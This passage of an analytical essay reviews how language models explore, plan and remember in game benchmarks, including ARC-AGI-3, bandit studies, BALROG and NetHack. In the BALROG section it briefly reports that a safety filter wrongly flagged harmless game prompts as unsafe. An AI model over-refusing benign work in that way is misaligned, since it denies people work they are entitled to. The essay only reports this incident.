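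Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. In ar25, by contrast, Opus correctly recognized in the first level that movements were mirrored. In the second, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

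The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. For example, it noticed the mirror in ar25 but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Most of these failures happened before planning in the narrow sense could begin. A player who wrongly believes that a click teleports a character will plan badly however carefully they look ahead. The analysis is therefore better evidence that models struggle to learn the rules than that they struggle to use them. However, it covers only public games. ARC Prize also had to run GPT-5.5 in a separate mode to get descriptions of its thinking, because the standard test did not return any.

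### Forgetting between moves

OpenAI suspected another cause for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on small puzzles, because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a game with thousands of steps. Its staff read the records and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its earlier moves and the short notes it had written with them, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again at each turn.

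The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. Opus 4.7 made its discovery about the mirror at step 227. By then, most of the game would have been dropped from the history of a player under that limit.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two of its own settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised the old history (compaction) instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

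ARC Prize replied that it tests every model the same way, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder reported that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the models would have been tested under different conditions despite using the same software, and the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in the table above would partly reflect the interface.

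### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The *Standard* harness keeps only what the model chooses to write down. The *Provider Adapter* harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games. Costs are per run, to the nearest $100:

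| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

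The best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median person among those who finished each level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person or better, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. This efficiency is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models succeed by trying everything, as StochasticGoose did.

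Astra's notes, written in a compact shorthand it developed for each game, give some idea of how it did this. In s5i5, which has coloured parts that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", recorded which cell to click to rotate something. In a different game, wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing.

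Unlike a planner that starts from a PDDL file, Astra had to choose what to represent, work out the rules from what it saw, and then use them. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra also wrote its own search programs.

The action counts support the view that the model works from its notes, because a player without a usable understanding of the rules would be very unlikely to beat the human baseline on almost every level of 55 unfamiliar games. Tidy notes alone wouldn't prove this, just as a tidy chain of reasoning doesn't prove that a model follows it.

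### Scores since September

ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score for each release without stating the harness. Where both figures are known, it gives the higher one. The Standard scores for later models in the table below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on results that ARC Prize published on 4 December.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
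| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 35.00% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 10.05% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 2.82% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 0.42% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 5.81% | – |
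| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 0.17% | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 2.55% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 100% | 70.3% |

The strongest models from three companies thus score close to the maximum on the benchmark, while most smaller models score close to zero. Some of the smaller models do well on a related task. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few examples on a static grid, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from well-chosen examples is evidently not enough for the games, where the player also has to produce its own examples by acting, remember them, and guess the goal.

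### Small open models in the competition

Small models have done much better in software built for these games. ARC Prize's 2026 competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won with The Duck the competition's first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry by the end of June. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a 27-billion-parameter language model that played by writing and running short programs. It could view the grid as a picture or as text, and it dropped its oldest messages to make room for new ones. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with ready-made tools than when left to improvise.

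The second- and third-place entries both showed pictures of the grid to Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, and asked it for its next moves in a fixed format. They also asked it to reflect regularly on what it had learned. The third-place entry could also propose several moves and choose among them, but its best run had all of that switched off.

Tufa Labs went on to win the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, Faisal reports, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked system, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using an open model on one graphics card. Its agents test ideas about the rules in short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, so these remain available after the earlier conversation is gone. Frieder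 attributes the result to a combination of many small design and training choices.

These scores measure something different from those of the commercial models, because the competition entries were specially prepared for the benchmark. ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes such systems. The entries do show that much smaller models can play most of these games when people who know the format have set up their memory and tools.

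### Was memory the bottleneck?

OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% as a landmark, and its announcement quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". The Next Web disagreed in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

There is good evidence that limited memory between turns held models back. Both of OpenAI's settings affect what the model retains, and neither gives it information about a game. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did, but with the adapter it hardly varied. This would be expected if a model without its earlier thoughts has to reconstruct them every turn. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter cut total tokens by 49%.

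However, the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with no reasoning, when there was no hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit must therefore come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history. Oddly, Astra also did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. Nobody has published a test of this guess, or of the two settings separately on Astra.

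Memory can't fully explain the scores, because newer models also improved greatly on the limited-memory harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in November. Using both memory settings together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, even on the easier public games. ARC Prize's early tests of custom harnesses also suggest that memory alone isn't enough. A Duke University harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 search its own history with code raised the model's score on a version of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness.

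The test itself may nonetheless have partly caused some of the spring failures. GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered, as a player with no memory of answering them would. Opus 4.7's failure in ka59 looks different, because it held on to its theory too firmly.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a test of a separate question. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Deciding what to record matters in long tasks, but it is a different skill from exploring or planning, and a low score doesn't show which of these the model lacks. The comparison with people is also strange, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, while the model's are erased after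 each move.

The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether models can work out an unfamiliar game, because the model still had to discover the rules, guess the goal and choose every move. The Standard score better shows how well a model copes when the software does not manage its memory. The choice of score also affects the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 in the list of best scores but trails it by 11 points in the Standard harness. ARC Prize has reported both scores since September.

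### New games, but how new?

A high score could also come from training on similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still have it generate and solve millions of similar tasks, until little in the hidden test is new to it.

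Results from Claude Opus 5 hint that a model may again have been trained on games similar to those in a benchmark. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but the results can't show what data Anthropic used. Kamradt replied that they don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

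The strong version of the familiarity view is still hard to maintain. The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones and from existing video games, and several companies' models now solve nearly all of them. If all these games count as familiar because the models have seen somewhat similar ones, the range of games familiar to them has become very large.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a model was one. Its games have a "tightly bounded scope and format". They are deterministic, so once a player has worked out a rule correctly, it never fails by chance, and each game has a definite goal that the player can reach in a short session. ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether models can come up with new ideas, and Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027.

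The score also combines the actions a player uses to explore and learn the rules with those it uses to carry out a plan. A player who explores carefully and then takes the shortest route can use as many actions as one who guesses the rules early and takes a detour. Astra's low totals show that it did both well enough in these games, but they don't show how it decides when it has explored enough.

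## Do models explore and weigh later consequences?

A player in an unfamiliar game has to decide when to stop trying things out and start using what it knows. Researchers call this the trade-off between *exploration* and *exploitation*. A player that always takes the option that looks best now will explore too little, because the benefit of exploring comes later. Choosing this way can also ruin a plan when the player knows every rule, because the first move that looks best may lead to a dead end. Some researchers think this tendency to favor immediate benefits explains many of language models' failures.

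### Two slot machines

The simplest test of exploration is the *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Suppose machine A gives one point 60% of the time and machine B 40% of the time. The player doesn't know these odds and has 100 plays. A *greedy* player tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the better average so far.

The probability that A gives no point on its first play and B gives one is 0.4 · 0.4 = 16%. A's average is then 0, and B's will always stay above 0 because B has already given a point, so the greedy player never goes back to A. It can expect about 39 points from the remaining 98 plays, compared with about 59 if it had played A. A longer game increases the loss, because the player never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

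A standard remedy, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus for options the player has rarely tried:

UCB(*a*) = average(*a*) + √(2 ln *t* / n(*a*)),

where *t* is the total number of plays so far and n(*a*) is the number of plays of machine *a*. Suppose the unlucky player has now played B ten times, with an average of 0.4, and A once. B's value is 0.4 + 0.69 = 1.09 and A's is 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so UCB goes back to A. By the averages alone, that play looks like a waste. It pays off only through the better choices it makes possible, and with one play left there would be no reason to make it.

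### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a version with five buttons. One button paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. They varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, replaced the list of past results with an average for each button, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only with all three changes.

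| Player, 100 rounds | Runs in which it never pressed the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 48% |
| UCB | 2% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 0% |

The GPT-4 figures come from only ten runs each, but a longer test with 40 runs gave a similar result. In that test the best prompt failed in 3% of runs, and the same prompt with the raw list of results failed in 12%.

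With the basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average in only about half of the rounds, so it was not simply greedy. When the researchers asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 explored too much, spreading its presses almost evenly to the end.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why models explore too little, using Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Given ten buttons and 50 plays, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only four buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried six or seven. Without written reasoning, all three tried only two or three.

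The researchers then tested whether the largest model could work out which button to press. They asked it to write down the UCB rule, calculate a value for every button and choose accordingly. They counted the calculation as correct if the right button got the highest value, which happened 87% of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 87% and 58% as 89% and 64%.) Researchers call this failure to act on a correct calculation the *knowing-doing gap*.

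The paper's example is less puzzling than that name suggests. Gemma correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite value and added "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest value, and it pressed green. In this case the model acted on its conclusion, but that conclusion was wrong because it contradicted the infinite value the model had just given the untried buttons.

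Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on bandit problems with reinforcement learning, which increased their rewards. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and a bonus during training for pressing an untried button raised it further, to about 70%. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised its average result from 0.15 to 0.75. They also say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap directly only in the largest model, which they did not retrain.

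The biggest improvement came from a simpler change, which was to have the software make the models try every button once at the start. The largest model then nearly matched UCB. It could use information well enough once it had it, but did not gather enough on its own.

The gap varies greatly between models. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options on Qwen 2.5-7B, which calculated the right choice only 13.7% of the time and acted on it in 41.6% of those cases. This model therefore failed more often at calculating the right choice than at acting on it. Random guessing would find the right option about 33% of the time, so many of the answers probably contained no usable calculation.

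Reasoning models seem to have a much smaller gap between judgment and action, at least in deciding when to use a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured this gap as the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always needed a tool, the gap was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the reasoning version.

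*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers another explanation for the gap. Some good strategies require random choices, and language models are bad at choosing randomly even when they know the right probabilities. This could matter in games that involve bluffing, but it can't explain Gemma's results, because UCB requires no randomness.

The percentages also don't measure how much the gap hurts performance, since a wrong choice may be nearly as good as the right one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore compares a model's winnings with what it would have won by acting on its own beliefs, and finds that the model wins less, even when it has stated those beliefs. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a 26-week stock-ordering task, uses a reference player that has the same information as the model. A player that could see hidden facts would be a misleading standard, because some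 of its advantage would come from things the model could not have known.

### Tempting first steps

Exploration matters when the player lacks information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that short-sighted choices ruin plans even when nothing is hidden. In their view, step-by-step reasoning amounts to giving each available action a score and taking the best:

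π(*s*) = the action *a* with the highest û(*s*, *a*).

Here û(*s*, *a*) is how good action *a* looks in state *s*, and nothing guarantees that it reflects what happens later.

To rule out other causes of failure, the team used deterministic tasks in which a route to the goal always existed. In most of them, the model answers a question by following links through Freebase, a large database of facts. For example, the model might need to find the official language of the country where a certain film director was born. The right first step is to follow the director's "place of birth" link, even though the "languages spoken" link looks promising.

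The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link. *Single step* takes the link with the best score. *Beam search* keeps the eight partial routes with the best total scores, extends each, and again keeps the best eight. *Look-ahead* follows each link for two steps before choosing. The team's own method, FLARE, adds a fuller tree search like AlphaZero's. A "trap" in the table is a first link that scores among the best but leads somewhere much worse than another available link does.

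| Method | Correct answers on CWQ | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

CWQ is one of three question sets, and the last three columns average all three. An experiment on the first step supports the team's diagnosis. The methods did equally well when the researchers forced the right first link, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap instead.

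### Why a wider search doesn't help

Beam search considers more routes but still ranks them by their scores so far. Suppose ten actions are available at the start. Nine are decoys that each score 1 and lead nowhere. The tenth scores 0 but leads to a large reward M on the following step. A beam of eight keeps only decoys and drops the good route before reaching the reward. A beam of 100 would avoid this trap but would fail in the same way with 101 decoys. Looking one step further solves the problem at any width, because the decoys are then worth 0 and the good action is worth M.

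Wang and colleagues prove this in general, and they also show that look-ahead has a similar weakness. If a player looks *k* steps ahead in a task of H steps, and every reward lies just beyond its view, it can miss at least

R · ⌊(H − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. A player that looks two steps ahead can thus miss four full rewards in a task of 13 steps.

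### The model or the method?

The proofs show that choosing each action by its score fails when the scores ignore the future, but they don't show that language models choose this way. Single-step choice can work very well with better scores. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer reached grandmaster level largely through single-step choice, because it had learned its scores from an engine that searched ahead.

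The single-step player in the experiments was greedy by definition, because it always took the link with the highest score. The models were LLaMA 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all 2024 models without dedicated reasoning training. The tasks were also short for a study of long-term planning, since CWQ questions typically take two to four steps.

The team's own results from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, weaken the claim that a model needs explicit search while it acts. FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of the 200 tasks, compared with 61.3% for ordinary step-by-step prompting of GPT-4o-mini. But a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which wrote out its thoughts and had no search program, reached 77.4%, about one task fewer than FLARE.

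Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on reasoning models from late 2026, but two studies have let somewhat older reasoning models choose for themselves. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, with at most 30 steps. Gemini 3.1 reached the target in 96% of the easy games but only 29% of the hard ones, whose shortest routes took seven or eight steps. GPT-5 reached it in 15% of the hard games and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16%.

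In most of the games that Ziomek and colleagues read through, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 first headed for a broad page with many links, rather than just picking the link that looked closest to the target. They often outlined several steps ahead, but had trouble when the plan failed. Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited in 86% of the hard games, although its reasoning usually included a statement that it was going in circles. It won only a tenth of those games, but won every hard game in which it didn't repeat a page.

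Looping may be partly a symptom of being lost, since a player who is already lost has more time to revisit pages. The test also measures knowledge, because the models had to guess where unseen pages led. The prompt listed the pages visited but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to rebuild its plan at every step, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in ARC-AGI-3.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of short-sightedness. The researchers had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. For 14 of the models, which did not include GPT-5 or Claude, they could read the full intermediate text and turn it into a tree of the moves considered. They then tested two rules for predicting the model's choice. One scored each move by the best play found anywhere below it in the tree, and the other scored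 it only by the position right after the move. The second, short-sighted rule predicted better for every model the researchers could fit. On turns where only one rule was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

The researchers also deleted parts of what three models had written and let them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision on 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate effects cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. The models had written out the later moves but apparently made little use of them. However, the test could miss some of that use, because a paragraph about immediate effects may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead. Chen and colleagues add that ignoring distant positions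 could be sensible for a model that often predicts them wrongly.

### Trying new options or checking old ones

The most relevant test of models from late 2026 also concerns exploration. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory search for the best protein variant. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and a model has 60 measurements to find a good one among 160,000. The measurements are noisy, so a high reading may be luck. The model can use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one.

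The table compares three of the five models with a simple fixed rule, which re-tests its best candidate a set number of times and otherwise tries candidates that differ from it by one letter. "Artificial" is a computer-generated set of values, and GB1 is a real protein whose letters the researchers scrambled to keep the models from recalling it. The best possible pick is worth 8.76 in both versions.

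| Player | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Fixed rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

The models erred in different ways. Opus 4.7 spent most of its budget checking candidates it already had. On the artificial values, Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little and often chose a winner from a single reading. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance and had an uncertain lead over the fixed rule on GB1. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the researchers set its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best.

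Much of the excessive checking seems to come from having too few new candidates to test. The simulated laboratory rejects most strings, so a model has to come up with ones that might work. On GB1, two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, tried averages of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, Opus 4.7 and both older models re-tested less, and the older two closed most of their gap to the fixed rule on GB1. A running summary of the results, which had helped GPT-4 with the five buttons, hardly changed how much they re-tested.

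The models ran with reasoning off or set to the minimum, so the results do not show how well they would divide the budget after thinking about it. GPT-6.1 Sol's high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show this either, because players of those games never have to judge whether a good result was luck.

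## What goes wrong in long video games and text adventures

ARC-AGI-3's games are short and have no randomness. To test models on longer, less predictable tasks, researchers usually use existing games that people play. The hardest one in common use is NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987. Each game has a new dungeon, luck affects every fight, death is permanent, and a win takes tens of thousands of turns. A drawback of using existing games is that players have written guides to most of them, so a model may know a lot about a game before playing it. In early tests, this knowledge helped surprisingly little.

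### Six games in BALROG

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) runs six existing game environments through one harness. Each round, the model reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. If the action is invalid, the harness returns an error message and makes a default move, such as a step north.

| Environment | What the player does | Typical turns | Time for a person to master | Score |
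|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow instructions such as "go to the blue ball" | 10 | Seconds | Completed or not |
| TextWorld | Explore a house and use objects by typing commands | 100 | Minutes | Share of subtasks |
| Crafter | Gather resources, make tools and survive | 1,000 | Hours | Share of 22 achievements |
| Baba Is AI | Push word blocks that change the rules | 100 | Hours | Completed or not |
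| MiniHack | Get through mazes, fights and box puzzles built from NetHack | 100 | Hours | Completed or not |
| NetHack | Fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it | 10,000–100,000 | Years | Based on human chances of winning |

NetHack's own points are a poor measure of progress, because a winner can finish with a few hundred thousand or several million. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, explains the replacement. From records of human games, the team calculated how often players went on to win after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level, which reflects the character's strength. If P(*d*) and P(*e*) are those percentages for the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a model reached, then

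progress = max(P(*d*), P(*e*)).

The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%. A score of 2% means the model reached a point from which about 2 in 100 people go on to win. Since few people win, most of the early game is worth only a few percentage points. The score is accurate only if a model deep in the dungeon is as well prepared as a person would be there. A player that runs straight down the stairs gets the same credit as one that arrives with good armour, although the first will probably die much sooner.

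In the first results, from 2024, even the leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, averaged only about 32% across the six environments. GPT-4o scored 78% in BabyAI but only 33% in Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*. No model solved any of MiniHack's box puzzles, a form of Sokoban. In NetHack, o1-preview scored 1.57% and GPT-4o 0.37%. The Gemini models failed every TextWorld task because Google's software wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe, so their zero there doesn't reflect playing ability.

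Some of the deaths in NetHack looked avoidable. Models ate rotten food or left the dungeon by its exit, which ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the same models correctly described the danger. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, a term Schmied and colleagues later used for models that calculated the right button but pressed another. But the two tests differ, because a question about rotten food directs the model to the relevant fact, whereas in the game the food is one item in a long description and the model has to consider the danger unprompted.

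### When pictures made play worse

The team also tested the models in five environments with a picture of the current screen added to the text. They excluded TextWorld, which has no pictures.

| Model (2024) | Text only, six environments | Text and picture, five environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |
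| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 8.4% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because only the text average includes TextWorld. Gemini scored zero there, so leaving it out raises Gemini's text average from 21.0% to 21.0 · 6/5 = 25.2%, which accounts for almost all of its improvement. Claude and GPT-4o both scored just over 40% in TextWorld, and without it each averaged about 31% from text alone. Adding images therefore lowered GPT-4o's average by about eight points and raised Claude's by four or five.

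Because the text already described the scene, a picture could help mainly by making the layout easier to grasp. Paglieri and colleagues suggest several reasons why adding one often made results worse. Vision models learn largely from captioned natural images, which prepares them to describe a scene rather than act in it. Most of those images also look unlike a grid of small game symbols. Claude's training had included operating a computer, which requires acting on what is on the screen. The models also saw only the current moment as a picture and received everything earlier as text. The team did not test these explanations separately.

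Some people now avoid the problem by giving the model no images. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared the game's starting zone for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. The model navigated using data from a private server and files of game information, so the result is evidence about how it acts on good information, but not about how well it interprets images.

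### How much memory is worth in NetHack

By default, BALROG shows a model only its 16 most recent observations. In a game of 20,000 turns, a model that finds a locked door on turn 100 has no record of it by turn 200 unless the observation is also stored elsewhere. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better memory would help Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly weak model from 2024.

The team first gave Qwen a folder of files, with commands to read, search and add to them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read complete records of play and rewrote the software and instructions around Qwen. In NetHack, Qwen's map file had filled with thousands of duplicate entries that made the useful ones hard to find, so Claude changed the format to give each location a single entry. The team kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on a fixed set of games. In a second stage, they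 trained a copy of Qwen on examples of its own good decisions about memory. That copy managed the files while the original model chose the moves.

The table sets the results beside scores from the official BALROG leaderboard, as Wu and colleagues quoted them in July 2026.

| Player | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 55.0% | 27.5% | 2.6% |
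| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% | 27.5% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, last 16 observations | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, first version of the files | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rewritten software | 47.3% | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rewritten software and training | 51.4% | 30.0% | 1.9% |

Just having files helped a little, but most of the improvement came from reorganising them and the instructions for using them. The training stage added much less. In MiniHack, it raised the success rate from 27.5% to 30%, which is one more success in 40 games.

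Some of the gain that Wu and colleagues attribute entirely to memory may have come from better advice about playing, because the rewrites could change any of the instructions and code that shaped how the model acted. Choosing rewrites by their scores on a fixed set of games also favours versions that happen to suit those games. The table does show that the software around a model can matter as much as the difference between a weak model and a strong one. It doesn't show that Qwen is as capable as Claude Opus 4.5, because Claude did not have the same files to work with.

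The NetHack figures are also very uncertain. They come from five games per model, and Gemini 3 Pro's 6.8% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so one unusually good game could account for much of its lead.

### A language model wins NetHack

For years, the best NetHack-playing programs followed hand-written rules. One of these, AutoAscend, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge at the NeurIPS conference, ahead of entries based on neural networks, though no entrant won the game itself. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that bots had won the game only twice by 2020, once by predicting its random numbers.

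GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. Kenny, who set up the run, believes it was the first recorded win by a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). In January he had thought that success would depend on a person carefully designing the harness. Instead he let Astra build its own, and he writes that he didn't read the code. Astra's harness added some structure to the terminal output, let the model send several actions at a time, used small programs for tedious jobs, and stored what the model learned in files. The model could also consult outside information, including the game's source code.

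Astra's win therefore can't be compared directly with the BALROG scores, which came from models with a short history and no reference material. The usual distinction between the model's ability and the harness's help also doesn't apply, because the model designed the harness. A weaker model given the same freedom might have built a useless one.

Ryan and colleagues, however, describe the wins by bots and by Astra as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and were introducing its own search program, which they say finds a winning path in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. Their doubts about reliability are still reasonable. Astra won on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the sturdier characters. Even if the three attempts had been independent trials of the same player,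 one win in three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Difficulty settings can also make a large difference. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models win over 90% of games of this card game at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest.

The win does show that a language model can keep a plan going through a game of this length. The 2024 BALROG paper had suggested that models of that time were too limited in depth and computation to solve the benchmark's reasoning tasks.

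### Forgetting with the whole history in view

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full game history in the prompt, so if a model forgets an earlier observation, the cause is not a harness that discarded it. The benchmark consists of 25 text adventures from Infocom, a company that sold such games in the 1980s. The player types commands and reads what happens. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of exact actions.

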